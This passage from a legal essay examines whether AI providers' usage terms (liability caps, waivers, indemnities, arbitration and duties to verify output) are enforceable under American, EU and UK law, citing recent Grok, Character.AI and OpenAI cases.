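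The clerk with 72 seconds per decision fits her description of a crumple zone, and so does a user whom the terms make answerable for everything an agent does. But some overseers have real control. Clifford could have bought the alarm, and a lawyer can read a case before citing it. If everyone who supervises a machine counted as a crumple zone, the people who can stop the machine would have less reason to pay attention.

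Many cases meet some of the conditions for passing on a safety duty but not others. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also found that Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Uber rarely checked the camera recordings that could have shown whether operators were paying attention. Vasquez knew the danger and could have braked, but Uber had little basis for expecting one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

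## When will a court refuse to enforce the terms?

Even if a user has a good tort claim, the usage terms may waive it, cap the damages, make her cover the provider's losses or send the dispute to a private arbitrator. To enforce any of these clauses, the provider has to show that she agreed to the terms and that the clause covers her claim. She can then argue that the law forbids enforcing it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) advise policymakers not to take AI companies' terms at face value until courts have tested them. In 2026 two judges considered the terms for Grok, xAI's chatbot, and found that the users in those cases had never agreed to them.

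### Did the user agree?

Hardly anyone reads usage terms, but that alone does not free a user from them. Courts generally hold people to terms they accepted unread, provided they had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them. A law firm's guide, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, explains how California courts sort websites by the way they ask for acceptance:

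- A scrollwrap page makes the user scroll through the whole contract to reach the "I agree" button.
- A clickwrap page has an "I agree" button and a link to the contract.
- A sign-in wrap page states that signing up means accepting the terms, and links to them.
- A browsewrap site treats simply using the site as acceptance.

Courts routinely enforce scrollwrap and clickwrap contracts but seldom enforce browsewrap ones. With a sign-in wrap, the result depends on the page's design. Under the test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), which the National Law Review quotes, a user who did not actually know of the terms is bound only if the site gave "reasonably conspicuous notice" and she did something that unambiguously showed her assent.

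Austin Skaggs, a Californian, created a Grok account in September 2025 and asked the chatbot about his finances and health. He now accuses xAI of disclosing private information to third parties. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms require, but on August 13, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave users adequate notice of the terms. According to PPC Land, the sign-up page had four buttons in a column on a black background, then a line for people who already had an account, then empty space, and a grey notice with white links at the very bottom. Freeman reasoned that a new user who had reached the line for existing customers would probably stop reading. The notice on the chat screen was inadequate because it sat far below the box where users type and its links were not underlined.

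Judge Noël Wise adopted that reasoning on October 22 in *Rose v. X.AI*, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Devin Rose had paid $30 for a month of xAI's SuperGrok subscription. He says the company charged him for three more months and made cancelling too difficult. xAI wanted an arbitrator to hear the case, but Wise found that the sign-up page had not given Rose proper notice of the terms.

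Companies can easily avoid such rulings. Goldman, a law professor who follows these cases, thinks the changes xAI needed were trivial (*Grok's TOS Formation Failed*), and requiring users to tick a box would probably have settled the matter. xAI cited five earlier decisions that had enforced its own clauses or those of its affiliate X. In two of them, the plaintiffs had admitted seeing the terms.

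OpenAI may have a similar weakness. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that a notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's home page says anyone who messages the chatbot agrees to the terms, but a person can send a question without looking that far. OpenAI still relies on the terms, arguing in August 2026 that a user who had accepted them could not sue over the sharing of her prompts, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In an earlier data breach case, OpenAI asked for arbitration, but the plaintiffs dropped their claims before the judge ruled, according to Alston & Bird. For Winters, the man with the blood clots, a lot could depend on what the screen showed when he started using ChatGPT in June 2024.

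A user who agreed to one version of the terms may not have agreed to the next. On August 11, 2026, the Fourth Circuit ruled for tenants who had paid a fee to use an online rent portal. The company could change its terms at any time without notice, so the court held that its promise to arbitrate did not count as a promise. Nearly all AI providers can change their terms on their own, and Anthropic treats continued use after it posts new terms online as acceptance. But the Fourth Circuit applied Maryland law, which requires the company to give something in return for the arbitration clause itself. A federal judge in Colorado took a different view in March, in a suit over the use of stored photographs to train AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026), one user was bound by the 2024 terms because the version she first accepted had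 told her that new ones might follow.

### Does the clause cover the claim?

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI because other people had used Grok to make sexualised images of her. The company countersued, relying on X's terms. She told Fortune (2026) that this was "ridiculous", since her case had nothing to do with her own use of the platform. But she conceded that she had seen the terms, and in June 2026 a federal judge in New York enforced the clause that sends disputes to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the judge refused in July to pause the transfer. The ruling decided only where the case would be heard, but it shows that a victim with an account can be worse off than one without. A California judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women with similar complaints, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker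 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Even a broad arbitration clause may not cover a claim for personal injury. Two families sued Character.AI in Texas over the effects of its chatbots on their children. The defendants relied on a clause covering "all disputes or claims" between the user and the company (MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025)). They argued that it also applied to the parents, who had not signed it. But an arbitrator found that one child's claims of negligence and strict liability fell outside the clause, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge let that part of the suit continue in court (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)).

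When a user dies, whether the family must arbitrate may depend on the state. California courts usually treat a wrongful death claim as belonging to the family, who never agreed to arbitrate. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that the family stands in the dead person's place and must arbitrate if that person would have had to.

### Unfair bargaining and unfair terms

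A court that finds that the parties have an agreement can still refuse to enforce a clause as unconscionable. Most American courts look for unfairness both in how the parties agreed (procedural unconscionability) and in what the clause provides (substantive unconscionability). A judge, not a jury, decides whether a clause is unconscionable, and under California's statute the judge looks at the circumstances when the parties made the contract.

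The leading California case is *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). Two employees who said they had lost their jobs through discrimination had signed a contract that made employees arbitrate such claims but left the employer free to sue. It also limited their recovery to wages lost before the arbitrator's award. The California Supreme Court required both unfair bargaining and an unfair term, but said that the harsher the term, the less evidence of unfair bargaining is needed, and vice versa. It refused to enforce any of the arbitration agreement because more than one part was unlawful.

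California courts treat an adhesion contract, which the weaker party can only accept or refuse as a whole, as somewhat unfair even if nobody hid anything. AI users cannot negotiate, so they can nearly always show this much unfairness, and the outcome depends on how harsh the clause is. A $100 cap on liability seems fair enough if ChatGPT wastes a user's afternoon, but grossly unfair if it contributes to brain damage.

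An older case shows what courts can count as unfair. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery the steering failed and she hit a wall. The small print on the back of the order form limited the carmaker's obligation to replacing defective parts. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit against her. Nearly every American carmaker used the same form, so a buyer who objected had little chance of better terms elsewhere. AI users are in much the same position because so many providers exclude the same claims.

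*Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965) was about what a seller knew of its customer's finances. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit for five years under a contract that let the store repossess all of them if she defaulted before paying off every item. The store then sold her a $515 stereo, knowing that she was raising seven children on $218 a month. A federal appeals court in Washington held that a contract may be unconscionable if one side had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favour the other, and sent the case back for findings on both. A chatbot provider knows little about a new customer, but if it requires her to accept revised terms two years later, it may by then have a long record of her questions about illnesses she cannot afford to have treated.

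Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020) is the closest case to one involving a condition nobody can meet. Uber's terms required David Heller, who delivered food in Ontario, to bring any claim against the company through arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting an arbitration cost about US$14,500 in fees, most of what he earned in a year. Eight of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the clause. The majority found that Heller had no bargaining power and that the fees made his rights practically worthless. It did not require proof that Uber had set out to exploit him. To apply this reasoning to a duty to check output, an AI user would have to show that the duty, like the fees, actually kept her from getting a remedy.

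### When somebody is physically hurt

American courts are much less willing to enforce these clauses after a bodily injury. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product. The drafters' comments explain that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to give up such rights fairly. Where a court follows section 18 and treats a chatbot as a product, a $100 cap does not limit an injured user's product liability claim.

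The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, reaches a similar result in section 2-719(3). A limit on consequential damages (losses that follow from the defect, such as hospital bills) is "prima facie unconscionable" if consumer goods injure someone, so the court presumes it is unfair unless the seller shows otherwise. The section makes no such presumption about limits on commercial loss. Smart glasses with a built-in assistant are plainly goods, while a ChatGPT subscription probably isn't, although a judge may apply the rule to it by analogy.

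If a chatbot is a service, the main California case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl entered a university research hospital after signing a form that released it from liability for its staff's negligence, and later sued over the treatment two doctors gave him. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest, and listed six signs of such a contract, not all of which have to be present.

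| Sign that a waiver affects the public interest | Tunkl's hospital | ChatGPT, asked about an illness |
|---|---|---|
| The business is of a kind that suits public regulation | Yes | Probably |
| The service is important, and a necessity for some people | Yes | Arguable; closest for people who have no doctor |
| The company offers to serve any member of the public who qualifies | Yes, though it chose patients who suited its research | Yes |
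| The company has far more bargaining power | Yes | Yes |
| The waiver is standard, and customers cannot pay extra for protection | Yes | Yes |
| The customer's person or property is under the company's control | Yes | Doubtful, since the user decides what to do with the answer |

*Tunkl* gives users a fair argument against enforcement if they asked a medical question, but none if they asked for a joke. Its last factor is whether the customer's person or property is under the seller's control. An agent that can empty a customer's bank account meets that factor better than a chatbot does.

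Courts do enforce many injury waivers, especially for recreation, because it is optional. In *Randas v. YMCA of Metropolitan Los Angeles* (1993), a California appeals court upheld a release against a woman who slipped by a swimming pool, although the form was in English and she could read only Greek. The court expected her to have someone explain a document before she signed it. Providers can use that case against users who say they did not understand the terms. Other states are stricter. Vermont's Supreme Court refused to enforce a ski resort's waiver in *Dalury v. S-K-I Ltd.* (1995), partly because the resort could inspect and maintain its slopes and the skiers could not. Even in recreation, Californians cannot waive a claim for gross negligence, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2007 after a disabled girl drowned at a city's summer camp. A provider might be accused of gross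 negligence if it had measured a dangerous pattern in its chatbot's answers and done nothing about it.

Courts usually enforce limits on liability for purely financial loss. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court decided that a company cannot cap its damages for wilful harm but can limit what it owes for an ordinary breach of contract. The cap therefore probably applies to the business owner who relied on ChatGPT's electronic signature, unless she can prove something worse than a careless mistake, such as fraud.

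### Is a duty nobody can perform unfair in itself?

A provider might argue that a user has no claim because she did not confirm an answer that she had no means of confirming. The law comes closest to forbidding this in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which governs warranties. A company that gives a "full" warranty on a consumer product may not require the customer to do anything except report the defect, unless the company can show that the extra duty is reasonable (15 U.S.C. 2304(b)(1)). The Federal Trade Commission's rules treat even mailing a registration card as an unreasonable duty, and that is much easier than checking a diagnosis.

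The Act does not apply directly to a chatbot, because it covers tangible products with written warranties, and AI providers sell a service without a warranty. But courts could borrow its approach to the burden of proof. A judge could ask OpenAI to show that the duty its terms place on users to evaluate output is reasonable for a person with no medical training, and only OpenAI is likely to have that evidence.

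General contract law also allows a court to excuse a condition that has become impracticable, if the condition was not a material part of the bargain and enforcing it would cause a forfeiture (*Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, section 271). In the standard example, a builder's payment depends on a certificate from an architect, who dies before he can issue it, and the builder still gets paid. An AI user has a weaker case because the provider never promised her anything she would forfeit by failing to meet the condition, and the provider would also argue that checking was a material part of the bargain.

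Neither ruling on Grok's terms reached this question, and it is probably still open for AI. A court would not need to find the duty to check unconscionable in general, since a pharmacist can perform it and it does a user no harm until someone holds it against her. A judge could more easily refuse to let the provider use the duty to defeat a claim by someone who could not perform it. The provider would answer that courts judge unconscionability as of the time of agreement, when it could not tell which users were able to check. That answer seems weak, because the provider chose to offer all of them the same terms.

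### Paying the provider's losses

An indemnity can make a user pay for losses that a jury attributes to the provider. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper uses an agent that wipes a client's records. The client sues her and the agent's provider and wins $80,000, and the jury finds the provider 75% responsible. Without an indemnity, the provider pays $60,000 and she pays $20,000. If the provider can enforce an indemnity for all losses connected with her use, she pays the whole $80,000 plus the provider's legal costs. If those costs are $30,000, she pays $110,000 in total. Anthropic's terms also let the company take over the defence of such a claim and require the user to cooperate, so she might be paying for a defence that she doesn't control.

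Newman and Sawicki use Elish's metaphor to call users "copyright crumple zones", because a user whose picture infringes copyright may have to reimburse the company whose model generated it.

Many courts will not let a company shift the cost of its own negligence in such general language. Texas has the strictest well-known rule. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction Co.* (1987), its Supreme Court required a contract to state specifically that one party will pay for the other's negligence. It later held that a clause which fails this test does not cover the cost of defending a negligence claim either, even if the company turns out to have done nothing wrong. California also demands particularly clear words when a company wants cover for its own active negligence. Anthropic names negligence in its clauses excluding and capping damages, but its indemnity mentions only the user's gross negligence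 and never the company's own. An injured third party's claim that Anthropic built its agent carelessly may therefore fall outside the indemnity, at least in Texas. (Anthropic's terms choose California law.)

A suit that xAI filed in Texas in July 2026 may test this. It accuses Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges, of using Grok to make sexual images of children. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is thought to be the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI wants Harwood to cover what it may lose in suits by his alleged victims, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

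The clause, which Techdirt quotes, covers "any and all claims" related in any way to the user's access, content or outputs. The quoted part does not mention xAI's own negligence, so under *Ethyl* it may not cover claims that the company released an unsafe product. xAI has chosen a favourable defendant, though. If the allegations are true, Harwood broke a rule that anyone can obey, and few judges will feel that he was treated unfairly. A ruling against him would therefore be weak evidence of how a court would treat the bookkeeper.

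### Who decides

If the terms require arbitration, a user may never get to put these arguments to a judge. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable except on grounds that would defeat any contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had advertised free phones and then charged them $30.22 in sales tax. California treated most bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unconscionable. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Act overrode California's rule because the rule interfered with arbitration.

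The dissenting judges pointed out that no sensible lawyer would take a case worth $30.22. AT&T had promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more in arbitration than the company's last offer, but few people with such a small complaint start a case. For somebody like Rose, who wants back $90, a class action may be the only realistic option. A ban on class actions matters less to a person with a hospital bill of $300,000, who can find her own lawyer, but arbitration still takes away her right to a jury and most chances of appeal.

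*Concepcion* lets courts strike down an arbitration clause that is unfair under ordinary contract law, as in *Armendariz*. But many clauses include a provision that lets the arbitrator decide whether the clause is valid. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), a court must enforce that provision unless the user challenges it specifically. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that the Texas families suing Character.AI complained of a "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy that left them no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide. The arbitrator later ruled for one of the families.

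OpenAI's 30-day right to opt out of arbitration makes its clause harder to challenge. In a 2016 case about Uber drivers, the Ninth Circuit held that a genuine chance to opt out meant the company had not forced the clause on them. But a user who never opened the terms won't know the 30-day period has started.

Courts do not always grant companies' requests for arbitration. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a court refused to order arbitration of ChatGPT subscribers' claims about Microsoft's cloud-computing deal with OpenAI, but dismissed their antitrust claim. Congress has also let people who allege sexual assault or harassment refuse arbitration. *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated* (Field, 2025) reports a California ruling that this law is not limited to workplaces, which could matter to people suing over sexual chatbots or images.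 Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

Newman and Sawicki worry that private rulings will also hinder the development of the law. An arbitrator who decided that a user could not have been expected to check a diagnosis would normally not publish the decision, so the next user would have to argue the point from the beginning.

### Children

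A child can usually disown a contract, including its cap, waiver, indemnity and arbitration clause. California lets minors do this until they turn 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies, the heirs can do it, so the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the suicide case against OpenAI, could disown any terms he accepted. They could not then rely on any terms that helped them. OpenAI could still argue that Adam's own conduct contributed to his death, because comparative fault does not depend on a contract.

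Minors can easily lose the right to disown a contract on a technicality. In a 2025 case, a girl had clicked a box confirming that she was over 18 to play the mobile game Coin Master. A federal court in California held that disowning the whole contract was not enough. If she wanted a judge to decide, she had to disown the specific provision that gave the question to the arbitrator (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, 2025). In 2026, another Californian court sent a suit over children's privacy on the game platform Roblox to arbitration after finding that users had received conspicuous notice of its terms (The National Law Review, *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED*, 2026). In Texas, however, a drone maker had trouble enforcing terms accepted by a minor who had downloaded its app (Volker, *Arbitration in the Fifth*, 2025).

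A parent in Hawaii is asking a federal court to treat ChatGPT's terms as void for children. The parent filed the suit, a proposed nationwide class action over children's data, on October 13, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. If it succeeds, OpenAI could not hold users aged 13 to 17 to terms it wrote partly for them.

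## Which statutes forbid shifting the risk by contract?

Americans who object to a clause mostly have to persuade a judge that it is unfair in their own case, while European legislators have ruled out some clauses in advance. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude that liability towards the injured person. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from December 9.

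The 1985 directive that this one replaces had nearly the same ban, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Article 4 now defines software as a product, and the explanatory recitals specify that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. A free service counts too if a company supplies it commercially. A $100 cap therefore cannot reduce what a European recovers for an injury caused by a defective chatbot.

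### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the instructions and labels, and also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the recitals, reasonably expected use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's loss of concentration or the behaviour of children. The business owner who approves her 150th email without reading it is in much the same position as that operator.

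Under another recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The American rule in comment l is similar, but the directive doesn't require the injured person to propose a better design. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, though courts use them to interpret the articles. A clear warning may still help a provider, because it can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

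Article 13 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the user was partly at fault. A provider could point to her failure to check an answer, and she could reply that she was not at fault for failing to do something she couldn't do. But another person's conduct doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the Florida Autopilot case, Tesla owed 33% of the victims' losses because the jury blamed the driver for the rest. If a European court found the car defective on the same facts, the manufacturer would owe the victims the full $129 million and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

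Article 15 of the directive protects only the injured person. If an agent injures a stranger, the provider has to compensate the stranger, but the directive doesn't stop the provider from using an indemnity clause to recover the money from the user. A consumer would need other law to challenge the clause.

The directive also limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although someone who takes over their claim, such as an heir, can sue as well. They can claim for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with these results for some typical accidents:

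| What goes wrong | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A defective agent deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| The family can download the photographs again for nothing | Probably no loss to compensate |
| The agent deletes a bookkeeper's client records | No, because she uses the data professionally |
| The agent transfers €5,000 to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
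| A defective companion chatbot contributes to a depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes |

Wrong answers are the hardest case, as they are in America. The recitals make software a product but exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A provider will compare its chatbot's answers with the newspaper's advice. An injured user can reply that a chatbot produces its advice by running software, which, according to the recitals, can cause damage "through its execution". The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

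The rules on evidence favour the user. Once she has made a plausible case, Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, which could include test results for an old model that nobody else can run. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without having to explain how the AI works.

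Directives take effect mainly through national laws, which most countries were slow to pass. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, out of 27 member states. Germany's parliament followed on October 8, and the law was published on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The total is therefore at least four and probably higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close to adoption. Austria had only a ministry's draft on December 4. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress by the time of the survey.

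A person in a country that has missed the deadline for adopting a directive generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for its delay. Even in Germany, the old rules still apply to a model released in November 2026 unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

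### The test for unfair terms

The older Directive 93/13 covers the losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, because it applies regardless of the type of harm. It governs terms that a business has not individually negotiated with a consumer. Such a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

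In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court of Justice explained how to apply this. A judge compares the consumer's position with the one she would have had under national law without the term. To assess good faith, the judge asks whether a business dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. A person with no medical training might well agree to check a chatbot's advice with a doctor, but she would be very unlikely to agree to give up any claim if she fails to spot an error herself.

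The directive's annex is an indicative list of terms that may be unfair, so a court can find a listed term fair or an unlisted one unfair. The list includes terms that limit liability for a consumer's death or injury, inappropriately limit her rights when the service is inadequate, or impose on her a burden of proof that should lie with the business. It does not mention a duty to check a product's output.

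An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that judges may not rewrite an unfair term into a milder one, because businesses would then risk little by using unfair terms. For example, a court that rejected a $100 liability cap could not replace it with a cap of €10,000.

OpenAI's duty to evaluate output is part of a group of clauses, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain all of them. The directive probably treats them differently:

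| Clause | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Output "may not always be accurate" | Fair. It gives information and requires nothing |
| Users should not rely on output as a substitute for professional advice | Fair as advice. Doubtful if OpenAI used it to defeat a claim over advice that ChatGPT had tailored to the user |
| Users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review "as appropriate" | Probably survives, because a court can read it as asking for ordinary care |
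| Users must ensure that output breaks no law | Doubtful if the model produced something unlawful that the user had no way of recognising |

The third result depends on Article 5, which requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language and gives the consumer the benefit of any doubt about their meaning. In a dispute with a consumer, a court therefore has to read "as appropriate" leniently, so that a layperson's ordinary review is enough. A clause like the one in Anthropic's American terms, under which users must not rely on any output without independent confirmation, is harder to read leniently. If a provider used such a clause against a European who couldn't check a translation, it would be much easier for a court to find it unfair.

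The directive does not let courts review terms that define the main subject matter of a contract if those terms are in plain language. OpenAI could reply that it sells unverified text, as a shop sells furniture for the buyer to assemble. This argument works fairly well for the statement that output may be wrong, but less well for a duty to find the errors, because that duty concerns who bears the loss when the product fails.

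Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms of the six chatbots they studied are likely to lack good faith and balance. They found that all six providers disclaimed assurances about quality, even to paying users. But no European court appears to have ruled on a duty to verify a chatbot's output, and the Italian case against DeepSeek ended in commitments to give better warnings rather than a ruling on its terms. Consumer groups can challenge standard terms without waiting for a user to be injured. A French group, UFC-Que Choisir, persuaded a Paris court to strike out many of Twitter's terms in 2018 and many of Google's and Facebook's in 2019.

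### What OpenAI leaves out in Europe

OpenAI's consumer terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom read quite differently from the American ones where mandatory law applies.

| | American consumer terms | European consumer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the service | "As is", without warranties | Provided with "reasonable skill and care" |
| Cap on damages | The greater of $100 and the last 12 months' payments | None |
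| Losses excluded | Indirect, consequential and similar losses | Only unforeseeable losses, and only if OpenAI was diligent and kept to its terms |
| Disputes | Arbitration unless the user opts out in time | The user's local courts |
| Duty to evaluate output | Yes | Yes, in nearly the same words |

The exclusion in the third row could matter a lot to someone like Scott Winters, the man with the blood clots. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that an injury from a wrong answer about symptoms was unforeseeable. Winters would still need a legal basis for making the company pay, but the contract would do little to block his claim.

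The comparison suggests that OpenAI can run a consumer service without a liability cap or compulsory arbitration. The company evidently thinks it can keep users' duty to evaluate output in Europe, and that duty is probably lawful there as an instruction to take ordinary care.

The same European document has an addendum for anyone who uses the service "for commercial or business use". It restores the American cap, applies California law and requires business users to indemnify OpenAI as far as the law permits. A self-employed translator who uses one account to plan a holiday and then to work on a client's contract moves from one set of rules to the other without seeing any change on the screen.

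### British law

The United Kingdom kept the European test for unfair terms when it left the EU. The test is now in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which also bans some terms outright. Under section 65, a business cannot use a consumer contract or notice to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence. Under the same section, a person does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to, or knowing about, a term that excludes liability for negligence. A British provider could not rely on a ticked box to show that a user accepted the risk of careless medical answers.

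The Act gives paying customers further rights that a contract cannot remove. Digital content must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and a business must perform a service with reasonable care and skill. People who use a free chatbot have fewer of these rights, although section 65 still protects them.

Business customers rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which has the same ban for death and injury. A clause limiting liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable. Reasonableness depends partly on the size of the customer's business, so a small firm on standard terms has a better argument against such a clause than a bank with its own lawyers. A contract governed by California law, like OpenAI's business addendum, may fall outside the Act.

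In 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance saying that businesses are responsible for AI agents that deal with their customers much as they are for employees, even if another company built the agent. The guidance covers a shop's duties to its customers, not a chatbot provider's duties to its users, but it rules out blaming the software for a mistake. Since April 2025, the authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

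CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the new Product Liability Directive. The rest of the UK still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which bars manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract but doesn't clearly cover software.

### American statutes and bills

The United States has no general equivalent of the 1993 directive, so the protection is scattered across state laws. One of the broadest is Section 1668 of California's Civil Code of 1872, which voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or a violation of the law. The California rulings on hospital waivers and wilful harm are based on this section, which usually doesn't invalidate waivers of ordinary carelessness.

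A New Jersey law forbids consumer contracts from stating that some of their provisions may be void in some places without specifying which ones are void in New Jersey. OpenAI's American terms state that "some or all" of the limits may not apply to the user, which the law appears to prohibit. This rule exempts warranties but not limits on damages. However, the state's highest court decided in 2018 that a person can sue only if the violation caused her some harm, and OpenAI would argue that California law governs the contract anyway.

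California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies specifically to AI. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The European directive's recitals contain a similar idea, that a manufacturer remains liable for a product it designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour.

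AB 316 does not restrict usage terms. It leaves in place caps, waivers and indemnities, along with other defences such as comparative fault and lack of causation. It also applies to people who use AI, so the freelance bookkeeper whose agent wiped a client's records cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence either.

The AI LEAD Act is only a proposal. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue for defective design or inadequate warnings. One clause would stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by their systems. That would help a small firm that builds its service on a large company's model. But courts would have to decide what "unreasonably" means, a question close to the one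 they already ask about unconscionable terms.

Legislatures have gone further in other trades. Most states restrict construction contracts that make a subcontractor pay for another company's negligence, because the larger company could otherwise impose that cost on subcontractors who need the work. New York voids waivers in which paying customers of gyms and swimming pools give up claims for the operator's negligence. A law that treated AI indemnities the same way would protect the bookkeeper without changing anything else in her contract.

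### Objections

Strict rules are costly, especially for small companies. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and was about to test a first app with outside users, thinks the new directive matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that make software. Neither a one-person firm nor Google can disclaim liability for an injury. But when a small software maker supplies a component to a larger manufacturer, the directive lets them agree that the manufacturer will not recover its losses from the supplier. The injured person keeps her full claim, so the contract divides the risk only between the businesses.

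Uneven national laws could fragment the market and increase litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, another law firm's review. Finland, for example, won't let a company escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany generally will.

If claims cost a provider enough, it may withdraw a service or start charging for it, and the people with the fewest alternatives could lose most. The likelihood depends on the number of valid claims. Suppose a provider has 100 million European users, and 100 of them a year win an average of €300,000. The total is €30 million, or 30 cents per user. If 10,000 people won that much, the cost would be €30 per user, and a free service would be hard to sustain. OpenAI's European terms are some evidence that a provider can bear liability without a cap, but an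 American ban could cost more because American juries can award much larger sums, including punitive damages.

The opposite complaint is that the European rules cover too little. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims, which can include financial loss, easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. In a debate that October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her answer is weak on compensation, because the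 AI Act mainly regulates companies and gives an injured person no general right to damages.

The gap matters more when agents handle money. On October 13, 2026, the American bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Product Liability Directive would not help a European customer in that position. She would have to rely on payment law, which limits some losses from unauthorised transfers, or show that the agent's provider broke its contract or was careless. If she was acting for a business, the unfair terms directive wouldn't protect her either.

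## What have courts said when a company argued that users could have checked?

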